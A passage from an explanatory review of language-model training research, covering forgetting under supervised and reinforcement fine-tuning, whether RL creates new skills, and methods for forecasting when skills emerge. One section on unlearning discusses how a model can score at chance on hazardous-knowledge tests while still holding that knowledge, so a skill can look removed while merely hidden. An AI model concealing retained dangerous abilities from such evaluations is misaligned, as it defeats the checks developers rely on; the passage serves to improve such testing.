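where *p*₀(*y*) and *p*(*y*) are the probabilities of answer *y* before and after training. Suppose a question has two correct wordings, and the original model gives each a probability of 50%. Moving to 60% and 40% gives a divergence of 0.02, while moving to 90% and 10% gives 0.51, although every answer is correct in both cases. In reinforcement learning, the model practices on answers it already tends to give. Supervised examples may require a wording it would seldom choose.

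In a small image task, the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method the researchers used. In the language models, it accounted for 71%. For the image task, they also built supervised labels that were fully correct and as close as possible to the original model's predictions. Training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the choice of target answers matters more than whether the method is supervised or reinforcement learning.

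Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion weights. Many reinforcement learning methods include a penalty for moving away from the original model. Removing this penalty made little difference in most cases, so it wasn't the main protection against forgetting. Supervised training on correct answers that the original model had written still caused considerable forgetting. Having the current model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially.

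One simulation used a model with one peak of probability for old knowledge and another for the new task. Supervised training moved some probability from the old peak to the new one, while reinforcement learning mainly moved the new peak. When the model started with only one peak, supervised training caused slightly less forgetting than reinforcement learning. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) cautions that such comparisons depend on the targets as well as the objectives, because one objective may fit only new data while the other fits a mixture that includes old behavior.

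One result contradicts the KL explanation. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared a model after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after further reinforcement learning. The model with further reinforcement learning diverged more from the original but kept more of its earlier abilities. It also shared 68% of the attention heads in the original circuit, compared with 52% for the model with only fine-tuning. But these circuits include about half of all the heads, so random sets of the same sizes would share 51% and 46%, respectively. The study covers one model with three billion weights, and its reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model, so it doesn't compare the two methods separately.

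Reinforcement learning does not always protect access to a skill either. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, GRPO reduced the score on the old requests to zero two steps sooner than supervised fine-tuning did. The old and new requests called for answers in the same format, so a new habit could easily spread to the old requests, whereas the general benchmarks in the other studies look much less like the new tasks. Mixing pretraining data into supervised fine-tuning is a simpler protection. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that it greatly reduces forgetting, even at high learning rates. The next section discusses whether reinforcement learning also adds skills.

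### Removing a skill or hiding it

Developers sometimes train a model to lose a dangerous or unwanted ability, which is called unlearning, and they treat a low test score as evidence that it worked. Chen, Chen and colleagues tried this on biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. When they trained only the components in the initial circuit, accuracy fell to 26%, about what guessing among four options would give. When they trained the whole model, it fell to 32%. But a model could also score 26% if it still had the knowledge and no longer used it on such questions.

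The speed of relearning can help tell these cases apart. Suppose a skill's strength is *ab*, where *a* is access and *b* is the procedure, and the loss is ½(1 − *ab*)², as in the simple models of earlier sections. A model with *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 1 has the same strength, 0.01, as a model with both at 0.1, so a test would give the same result for each. Under gradient descent, the first model gets back to half strength in 0.6 units of time, while the second takes 2.3 because it has to rebuild both parts.

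*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a similar result for language models. Fine-tuning a model and then reversing the change can restore its overall score on a desired behavior without restoring the probabilities of the individual answers behind that score. Two checkpoints can therefore have the same score but relearn at different speeds. The derivation does not establish how common these hidden differences are after unlearning.

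A success is therefore better evidence about a model's abilities than a failure. A model that reliably solves new problems has the skill in some form, but a model that fails may lack the skill, or the test may not have triggered it. Someone who needs to rule out an ability, such as a developer checking for dangerous knowledge, should vary the wording, try cues and examples, and see whether a little further training brings the ability back. Cues and training can also give a model an ability it lacked, so the same procedure should be tried on a comparable model that never had the skill. The finished model needs its own test, even if earlier versions were tested, because one more stage of training can hide an old skill or make it available again.

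## Whether reinforcement learning creates skills or strengthens existing ones

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on answers it writes itself, whereas supervised fine-tuning can show it answers it would never have written. Researchers disagree about how much this limits RL. Some think RL only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do with enough attempts, while others think it can teach a model to combine skills in ways it couldn't before. Experiments support both views, and the outcome seems to depend mainly on how often the model already produces complete solutions and on which problems it practices.

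### What the reward can act on

Most of these studies use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer a reward *r* of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training signal for an answer is its advantage,

*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If one of eight answers is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct answer then has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.38, so training makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

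RL can reward only what a model already sometimes produces, but that range can grow during training. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight attempts will contain a correct answer. However, the model uses the same weights for every problem, so rewards on easier problems can raise its success rate on harder ones until it starts to receive rewards on those too.

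### How to read pass@k

Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, to find out what the model can sometimes do. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 5%, that chance is 56% for 16 attempts and almost 100% for 256.

A hypothetical test has 100 problems. Before RL, a model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems and no chance of solving the other 20. RL run A leaves it with an 80% chance on each of 60 problems and no chance on the other 40. RL run B leaves it with a 50% chance on each of the original 80 and a 2% chance on each of the other 20.

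| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 4% | 45% | 80% |
| After run A | 48% | 60% | 60% |
| After run B | 40% | 86% | 99.9% |

After run A, the trained model does much better than the original on a single attempt, but the original solves more problems when both get enough attempts. Researchers interpret this pattern as amplification, meaning that training strengthened existing skills. After run B, the trained model solves more problems however many attempts both models get, which researchers interpret as a sign of new skill.

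Testing a model with repeated attempts doesn't show for certain whether it already has a skill. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts on average, it will fail every attempt in 99% of tests with 1,024 attempts, and the problem will look impossible for it. Guessing can also make a model appear to have a skill it lacks. If a problem has 11 possible answers, a model that picks at random has a 99.8% chance of being right at least once in 64 attempts.

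### The case for amplification

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. As in run A, the trained models did better on one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given more attempts, in mathematics usually after tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. So RL can narrow the range of problems a model solves on the task it practices, even though it tends to cause less forgetting of other tasks than supervised fine-tuning.

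The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 grade-school problems that the original model rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the original models' success. They also report that the original model was likely to produce the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two competition problems. By contrast, a model trained on solutions from a stronger model solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts tested.

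RL can produce large gains without adding any new strategy. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on arithmetic that wraps around at 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations. Others give the result and ask for the starting number. Working forward suits the first kind and working backward the second, though either method can solve both. The researchers then used RL on problems with six to nine operations, more than in the fine-tuning data, and measured accuracy on new problems of that length:

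| Strategies in the fine-tuning data | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both, chosen at random | 47.0% | 95.7% |

Within about 40 training steps, the model with both strategies learned which one to use for each problem. The backward-only model improved from 39% to 96% on the problems that suit its strategy but stayed at 12% on the others. RL improved the selection and use of existing strategies but didn't add a missing one. Improving a strategy also required RL on problems longer than those in the fine-tuning data. When the problems were the same length, both single-strategy models got slightly worse at longer ones.

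### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that crossing curves are to be expected when a model can already solve most of the test problems with enough attempts, because RL then provides little incentive to learn anything new. To control what their model had learned, they wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. For example, if *f* removes repeated letters and *g* reverses the string, then *f* turns "hello" into "helo", and *g*(*f*("hello")) is "oleh".

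Llama-3.1 8B first solved problems that each used one function, with the function's definition in the prompt. The researchers kept its correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these examples, so that it had to remember what each function does. They then trained it with RL on problems that nest two functions, rewarding only the correct final string. The test problems combined functions that the model hadn't practiced during RL.

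Accuracy on three nested functions rose from 5% to about 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%. On problems with one or two functions, the gap between the models before and after RL shrank as the number of attempts, *k*, grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. But with five functions, the gap widened from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024 attempts.

The model's mistakes changed too. Before RL, it usually ignored or misunderstood the nesting in three-function problems. Afterwards it never ignored the nesting, and most of its errors came from working out a single function wrongly. Part of what it learned carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model with some basic Countdown training solved 17% of three-number puzzles. After RL on the string problems, but none on Countdown, it solved 35%. A model with the same RL but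 no Countdown training failed completely.

Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, in which the model repeatedly writes solutions and trains on the correct ones. After training this way on the same two-function problems, the model reached only 15% accuracy on problems with two functions and at most 2.6% on problems with three, compared with 64% and 27% after RL. One likely reason is that rejection fine-tuning uses only the successes, while RL also makes failed approaches less likely.

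Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, provide evidence that RL can create new skills. They trained a transformer from scratch on chains of symbol-rewriting steps, so they knew exactly what training data it had received before RL and could check every step it wrote. RL first made the single steps more reliable. The model then began merging several steps into one valid step and reusing these shortcuts. Rejection fine-tuning instead produced many invalid shortcuts. In a second test, on simplifying logic circuits, a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters could find compressed solutions within 16 attempts after RL. Before RL, it had rarely found them in 1,024 attempts.

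Before RL, the model in Yuan and colleagues' experiment could already solve some two-function problems, and it had probably seen many nested function calls in code during pretraining. RL made its occasional success reliable, which fits the amplification account. But that account doesn't fit the model's later success at depths where it had almost always failed.

### Practicing parts or practicing combinations

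Yuan and colleagues also tried RL on single functions only. Accuracy on single functions rose to about 90% but stayed below 25% with two functions and near zero with more. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills likewise improved those skills but seldom helped with problems that required combining two of them.

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the step where models fail. In one task, the model edits a list such as [1, 2, 3] by inserting 4 at position 2, deleting position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1. Positions count from zero, so the answer is [2, 5, 4, 3]. One version of each model practiced single operations, and another practiced whole sequences. Practicing sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations, but practicing single operations brought little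 or no gain on sequences that mixed insertions with deletions, regardless of how many times they switched between the two. The pattern was the same for models from three families, with four to eight billion weights.

The accumulation of small errors over a sequence can't fully explain the problem. A model that gets each operation right 95% of the time completes ten in a row 60% of the time. Raising its accuracy to 99% per operation would raise that to 90%, so even a modest gain on single operations should help a lot with sequences. It didn't, so the gain evidently failed to carry over to operations in the middle of a sequence, where the model has to work from a list it produced itself.

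Programming is an exception. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model practiced writing programs that simulate one kind of behavior at a time, such as gravity or a moving box. It then wrote correct programs for unseen combinations of these behaviors in 60% to 70% of cases, up from almost none. The researchers suggest that these combinations are easier because the model can join two pieces of code without a new line of reasoning. But its success rate on truly new kinds of motion stayed near zero.

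If practice on combinations is what matters, developers can combine problems they already have. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) chained pairs of mathematics problems. They called the answer to the first problem *X*, replaced a number in the second with *Y*, and added a sentence relating the two, such as "*Y* is 6 less than *X*." The model has to solve the first problem to find the missing number in the second.

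Chaining also restores the training signal from problems that have become too easy. When the researchers used ordinary RL on 12,000 problems, their model soon answered about three-quarters of them correctly on every attempt, so only about 3,000 still taught it anything. These are average scores, in percent, on six benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge:

| Qwen3 model | RL on original problems | RL on 12,000 chained problems | RL on 199,000 chained problems |
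|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 28.1 | 30.3 | 31.4 |
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 33.6 | 34.9 |
| 14 billion | 37.5 | 40.9 | 41.8 |
| 30 billion | 29.2 | 40.7 | 39.7 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more, but most of that trend comes from the largest model. After ordinary RL, that model scored lower than the 14-billion-parameter model, so its large gain may partly reflect an unusually low baseline.

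The link between the two problems matters. When trained on the same pairs without a link, the smallest model scored 24.8, lower than when trained on the original problems. When the researchers kept the link but gave the model the value of *X*, it scored 28.0, no better than with the original problems. Training on linked pairs also raised its accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%. These are all average scores per attempt, so they show that chained problems are useful for training, but not whether the models can now solve problems they couldn't solve before.

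### Which combinations come first

A chain is only one way to combine skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses Countdown to compare solutions with different shapes. With the numbers 3, 4, 5 and 7 and a target of 24, one solution is (5 + 3) × (7 − 4). Drawn as a tree, it is balanced, because each side of the multiplication combines two numbers. With 1, 3, 4 and 6, the same target can be reached with 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4). This tree is lopsided to the right, because the first division has one number on its left and three on its right.

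The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three and four numbers. The models mastered balanced solutions first, then those with the three-number part on the left, and had most trouble when that part was on the right. The table gives the share of solutions of each shape that were correct at the end of training, for four-number solutions whose main operation is division:

| Weights | Balanced | Three numbers on the left | Three numbers on the right |
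|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 88% | 77% | 61% |
| 3 billion | 85% | 77% | 76% |
| 7 billion | 91% | 83% | 80% |

The researchers made all the solution patterns about equally common, so frequency can't explain this order. They attribute it to the model writing from left to right. To start with "6 ÷ (", the model has to choose to divide 6 by something before it has worked out the three-number part. The order was different under supervised fine-tuning, so it isn't simply a property of the puzzles. RL may favor balanced solutions because the model produces them more often on its own and so gets rewarded for them sooner.

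Park and colleagues also removed one three-number pattern, A ÷ B + C, and all its four-number extensions from the training puzzles. The model still learned to use these patterns during training, starting with the three-number one. The original model could already write such expressions but almost never used them for puzzles that needed them, even when given 512 times as many attempts as in training. RL largely taught the model when to use a pattern.

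### How much has to be there already

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested how much success depends on the component skills. They invented biographies and trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights to answer some questions from memory and others from facts in the prompt. A combined question might ask what the business partner of a magazine's chief editor does for a living. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to remember the partner.

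After RL on 12,800 questions that required two skills together, a model that had already learned each skill separately nearly doubled its accuracy on such questions. Models that had learned only one of the skills ended up far behind it, as did models fine-tuned on a small number of combined questions, even though the fine-tuned models had started RL at a similar accuracy. In pass@k tests, the model trained on both skills separately stayed ahead of its pre-RL version at up to 512 attempts, while the gap for models fine-tuned on combined questions had closed by 32 attempts.

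Strong component skills clearly helped RL here, much as models usually learn composite tasks after their parts during pretraining. But before RL, the model with both skills answered 24% to 35% of the combined questions correctly, depending on how familiar the questions were. RL could reward these correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show that it can create a combination the model never produces.

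Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a case in which good component skills weren't enough. They chained their arithmetic problems, so that the answer to one part was needed in the next, and used RL on chains of three to five parts. If the fine-tuning data had included two-part chains, RL brought large gains. If it had included only single problems, RL brought none, although the model could solve the parts. They point out that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The two experiments differed in several ways:

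| | Yuan and colleagues | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 8 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Simplest combination in RL | Two functions | Three parts |
| Problems available for RL | 50,000 | 1,024 |
| Answers per problem | 16 | 8 |
| Penalty for moving away from the starting model | None | Small |
| Chance of guessing the answer | Almost none | 1 in 11 |

The most important difference between the two studies is probably whether training included the simplest combination. Suppose a model correctly carries a result from one part to the next 10% of the time and makes no other mistakes. It solves 10% of two-part problems, 1% of three-part problems and 0.01% of five-part problems. Yuan and colleagues' model could earn rewards on the easiest problems and build on them, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model had to start with harder ones.

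Guessing may have made things worse. A model that answered at random would get at least one answer right in 53% of groups of eight, so without two-part examples, RL may often have rewarded faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right symbol.

Model size is a less convincing explanation. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, used models with four to 32 billion weights, including Llama-3.1 with eight billion. They found that the ability to compose came from fine-tuning on a few examples without shortcuts, and that RL maintained it but didn't extend it to deeper combinations. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' study, by contrast, RL extended two-part chains to five. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports a similar extension on the kind of string problem Yuan and colleagues used, after fine-tuning that included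 worked combinations. The studies agree that RL can do little without some successful combinations to start from, but no one has yet tested the differences in the table one at a time. The most useful test would be to repeat Krishnamurthy and colleagues' failed run with two-part problems in the RL data.

### Predicting the result from the starting model

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes two measurements to make before RL. Full-solution support is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in many attempts. Primitive coverage is the model's accuracy on its weakest component skill when each skill is tested separately. If both are high, RL should amplify what the model can already do. If only coverage is high, the model has the component skills but has trouble combining them, and RL will work only if the model finds some complete solutions. If both are low, the model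 needs other training first.

Qu tested this on three small models with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end. G adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 8 becomes 1. F followed by G therefore turns 38142 into 81423 and then 11423. Each problem needs two to four operations and includes both kinds. The reward requires every intermediate string to be right, which rules out lucky guesses. The table gives pass@1 before and after the same amount of RL, averaged over three seeds:

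| Fine-tuning before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17% | 0.1 → 23% | 0.5 → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0% | 0 → 48% | 0 → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6 → 45% | 55 → 98% | 5 → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75 → 99% | 96 → 99% | 19 → 87% |

The experiment in the third row reproduces the conflict between the earlier studies. All three models carried out F and G almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems in 64 attempts per problem. RL then taught Gemma to combine the operations but did not teach the other two. Qu found that, before RL, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Its success rate may have been as low as one in about 20,000 attempts, which was apparently enough for RL to teach it the combination.

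Qu doesn't report how accurately the two measurements predict the outcome, but the full results allow a rough count. They cover 18 starting models, including three that RL didn't improve after they had learned F and then seen 100 combinations. Predicting that RL will help whenever a model solves at least one test problem in 64 attempts is right for 17 of the 18, all except Gemma in the third row. Predicting that it will help whenever a model has mastered both operations is right for only 13. The second rule fails for the two Qwen models in the third row and for all three models in the second row, which could use G within a combination but almost never when asked for it alone. Qu accordingly doesn't claim that primitive coverage predicts the outcome better than full-solution support.

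The score of 17 out of 18 overstates the method's accuracy, because the rule comes from the same results it predicts and many of the cases are easy. The rule also predicts only whether RL will help, not how much, and the gains ranged from 3 to 68 percentage points. The Gemma exception would be hard to avoid, because a model that succeeds once in 20,000 attempts would more often than not have no successes in a test of 9,600. To rule out a gain from RL, a developer would have to sample about as many answers as the RL run would, and might as well start the run and see whether any rewards appear.

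## Forecasting when a skill will appear

A forecast is useful if it takes less compute than the training it predicts, or if it comes early enough for someone to act on it. Researchers may forecast skills that should appear later in the same run, in a larger model, or after further training, as in Qu's predictions for RL. Success at one kind of forecast is weak evidence about the others. Within a run, researchers can examine the model that will acquire the skill, but to forecast for a larger model they have to rely on smaller ones. Fine-tuning and RL also change the data and the objective, so a trend from pretraining may not continue.

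### What a forecast needs

A useful forecast has a lead time, which is the time between the warning and the skill's appearance. It has an error range, such as "between steps 6,000 and 6,300", and a record of how often skills have appeared within such ranges. It also has a false-alarm rate, which is how often a run in which the skill never appears still triggers a warning. Most studies have no such runs, so they cannot measure this rate.

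A forecasting rule can put training runs in exactly the right order by when a skill appears and still give no advance warning, if its alarm goes off only when the skill appears. Liu and colleagues' reconstruction of learning curves from task vectors gives no advance warning either.

### An early warning of induction heads

Howe measured all three quantities for one skill, copying with an induction head. The precursor was the formation of the previous-token head that an induction head depends on.

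Howe trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language. Thirty had two layers, were trained on text with repeated passages and differed only in seed. The other 15 could not learn to use repetition to predict tokens, because ten were trained on text without repetition and five had only one layer. Howe counted the skill as present once repetition lowered the loss on repeated tokens by at least 2 in two consecutive tests. The alarm forecasting the skill was triggered when a first-layer attention head reached a previous-token score of 0.10, where a head that always attends to the previous token scores 1.

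In the 30 normal runs, the rank correlation between alarm time and emergence time was 0.977, and the median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the time the models took to acquire the skill. None of the 15 blocked runs set off the alarm. A rule based on training loss had the same correlation, but its median lead was only 50 steps, even though Howe chose its threshold with hindsight. The loss rule mostly detected the change while it was happening. The models' first slight improvements at copying were unrelated to when the skill arrived (correlation −0.03).

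Howe used 15 of the 30 runs to set an error range 300 steps wide, and the skill appeared within that range in all 15 others. Across all 30 runs, the skill appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Someone who knew this and always predicted the midpoint, step 6,525, would have been off by at most 875 steps, compared with about 150 using the alarm.

### Tests fixed in advance

Before training any new models, Howe fixed the rule that the skill should appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. It did so in all ten runs of a wider model on text with less repetition, and in nine of ten runs on a new artificial language. Each condition also had three blocked runs, and none of them set off the alarm.

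Howe next tried to break the rule. In the earlier languages, the current token was enough to predict the next one except where a passage repeated, so a model had little use for a previous-token head other than for induction. Howe built a language in which the next token also depended on the token before the current one. This made a previous-token head useful even to a model that could never learn induction, and the alarm went off in all ten blocked runs.

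The fix required two signs in the same test, the previous-token head and a slight improvement on repeated text. This combined alarm never went off in the ten blocked runs. In ten normal runs, it ranked the emergence times correctly and went off a median of 1,900 steps before emergence. Howe specified the combination before the test, which makes the result more convincing than if the fix had been found afterwards.

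The fixed delay failed when the pace of training changed. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size made the gap between the alarm and the skill about 2.3 times as long. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm typically came at 84% of the steps the skill took to appear. Howe therefore replaced the delay with a ratio, predicting that the skill would appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step. This prediction held in all five runs of a further test, which used a learning rate not included in fitting the rule.

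The ratio gives a much looser forecast. After an alarm at step 5,500, the forecast range is steps 6,105 to 7,480, which covers most of the period when the original 30 runs acquired the skill. Because the range is so wide, five successful forecasts are weak evidence for the rule. The actual ratios in those five runs ranged only from 1.16 to 1.23, so a narrower rule might have worked too.

These are the most carefully tested forecasts of a skill's timing so far, but they cover only one skill, with a known mechanism, in tiny models. The correct version of the alarm never went off in 33 blocked runs, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9% (at 95% confidence).

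Public checkpoints add only a little evidence. The previous-token head came before copying in Pythia and in two generations of OLMo. In OLMo-2 it had formed by one billion tokens, when copying was still absent. But all five Pythia models that Howe examined learned to copy at about the same point, so there was no difference in timing to predict. For most of the skills that worry developers, no precursor is known, and nobody trains a frontier model several times with the skill blocked.

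A warning sign that works well can also fail when a developer changes the training recipe. In the ordinary runs of Howe's experiments on grokking, the overall size of the weights was a good predictor of when a network would learn the general rule. When Howe intervened to control that size, the median advance warning it gave fell to zero.

### From average loss to a particular skill

Scaling laws already let developers predict the loss of a larger model, so an obvious approach is to convert that loss into accuracy on a task. One common formula is

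accuracy = *a*e^(*cx*) + *b*,

where *x* measures how well the model predicts held-out text, and researchers fit *a*, *b* and *c* to models they already have.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that accuracy improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the rest, as the models improved, accuracy got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend.

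The choice of held-out text can reverse a comparison between models. Models trained on the RedPajama corpus became good at a conversation test sooner than models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, when the researchers measured loss on C4. The models trained on C4 were sooner when loss was measured on computer code.

Some of the irregular cases may come from the set of models rather than the skill. BoolQ, a reading test, seemed to have no trend in one group of models, but those models had similar losses, and a trend appeared in a group with a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues point out that the 39% figure reflects current practice, so it doesn't mean that 61% of skills are inherently unpredictable. A developer should still check the relation for each task before relying on it.

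### Fine-tuning a weak model to reveal a coming skill

If every existing model performs at chance on a task, there is no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, get a signal by fine-tuning these models on the task. Fine-tuned models start to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, that is, at an earlier stage, and more fine-tuning data moves the starting point earlier still. The researchers describe the accuracy of a model with pretraining loss *L* as

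accuracy = *A* max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*.

Accuracy stays at its floor, *B*, until the loss falls below *E*, and then rises in a straight line. With *D* fine-tuning examples, the starting point is

*E*(*D*) = *k*(ln *D*)^α + *C*.

The researchers fit this curve to models fine-tuned on different amounts of data. They then set *D* to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate the loss at which a model will begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

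They fitted the curve to checkpoints of a model with three billion weights, which performed at or near chance, and checked it against models with seven and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early they could have made a successful prediction:

| Task | Compute needed for the skill, relative to the compute behind the forecast |
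|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

A tolerance of 0.1 in loss is fairly loose, because a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. In a separate forecast for Llama 2, Snell and colleagues predicted that success on a hard programming test would begin at a loss about 0.15 below that of the model with 70 billion weights. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion weights, more than four times as many, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They had no model of that size to check the forecast.

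The larger models learned all four tasks in the main test, so the study could not measure how often the method predicts a skill that never appears. It is unclear why the method works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that pretraining would have made later, or it might bring out an ability the model already has. In the second case, the method would detect a hidden skill as well as forecast its appearance in ordinary use, and both would matter to a developer worried about misuse. The method needs training examples of the skill, and the researchers expect it to work less well for agents that have to combine many skills.

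### How well a model follows an expert's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still assign a high probability to each correct step when given the steps before it. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, use these probabilities as a signal before accuracy rises. They give a model a solution written by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and measure the model's predictions at every token. One measure is how often the expert's token is among the model's five most likely choices. Combining ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 proxy metrics.

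A combination of these metrics ranked 18 finished models in an order that had an average correlation of 0.81 with their results on hard reasoning tests, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. The researchers chose the combination using other tests and only some of the models, so it wasn't tuned to the hard reasoning tests. The metrics therefore capture more about reasoning than average loss does, but ranking finished models doesn't predict when a skill will appear.

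The same study made forecasts for larger models by training very small ones on 25 candidate collections of text. In more than 85% of pairs, a single proxy metric correctly predicted which collection would produce the better billion-weight model. This took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to train the larger model. Matching that success rate by testing the small models' accuracy directly took about 10,000 times as much compute as using the proxy metric.

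For forecasts within a run, Patel and colleagues fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps of Olmo 3 7B and predicted its accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. These are the errors in percentage points for four of the tests and for the average of all ten:

| Test | Forecast from proxy metric | Forecast from loss | Forecast from number of steps |
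|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of ten tests | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy forecast was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests. The paper calls it comparable on the other five, which is hard to accept for ARC Easy and OpenBookQA. The forecast's advantage is that it avoided the largest errors. Each figure comes from a single end point of a single run, so nobody knows how much the errors would vary with another seed.

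On the hard reasoning tests, the researchers extrapolated the proxy metrics but not accuracy. They did the same for the stages after pretraining, predicting the metrics at nearly twice the compute with an average error of 3.8% of the metrics' range. The chosen metrics had a correlation of 0.84 with accuracy at those checkpoints, so the approach is promising for forecasting further training, although it doesn't predict the skill directly.

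### Language models as forecasters

An experienced researcher can often guess how a training run will end from its settings and the start of its curve. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do the same, using the logs of 682 real runs. The model predicts the rest of a run's loss or reward curve from the first 20%, the settings, a description and parts of the code.

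The study scores a forecast by comparing its error with the error from predicting that the last value will never change. A score of 0 means the forecast is no better than that simple prediction, and 1 means it is perfect.

| Type of run | Leading language model | Best curve-fitting method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning, mostly loss | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| RL, mostly reward | 0.43 | 0.13 |
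| Runs shared by the public, often with sparse logs | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The language models had little advantage on smooth loss curves, because the shape of the curve is already enough to predict most of what follows. Reward curves are more relevant to forecasting skills, since reward usually measures success at the task being trained. On reward curves, the best model's typical error was still 57% of the error from assuming no change.

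Language models clearly helped when they could use information that the curve did not yet contain. The researchers trained small models, some of them with a change to the code that took effect only after the first 20% of the run. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly named the run that would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking whichever run was ahead at the time was correct for 46% of the pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that the change would raise the final loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116. Adding the complete curves of three related runs to the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves by 39%.

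Failing runs were much harder to recognize. Zhao and colleagues allowed each monitor one false alarm for every five healthy runs. Excluding a monitor that relied on the same measurement the researchers had used to label many of the failures, the best monitor caught 41% of them. If one run in ten fails, that monitor would stop about 22 of every 100 runs, and 18 of those would be healthy. The study also tested predictions of whole curves rather than single skills, so even its best results don't show whether a language model could predict when a particular ability will appear.

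### Agents that learn from experience

An agent can get better at a task without any change to its weights, by keeping files, notes and feedback from earlier attempts. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, studies this kind of improvement. Five models worked for 12 hours at a time on 134 tasks in areas such as science, software and games. Averaged over all the tasks, a model's best score so far followed a log-sigmoid curve:

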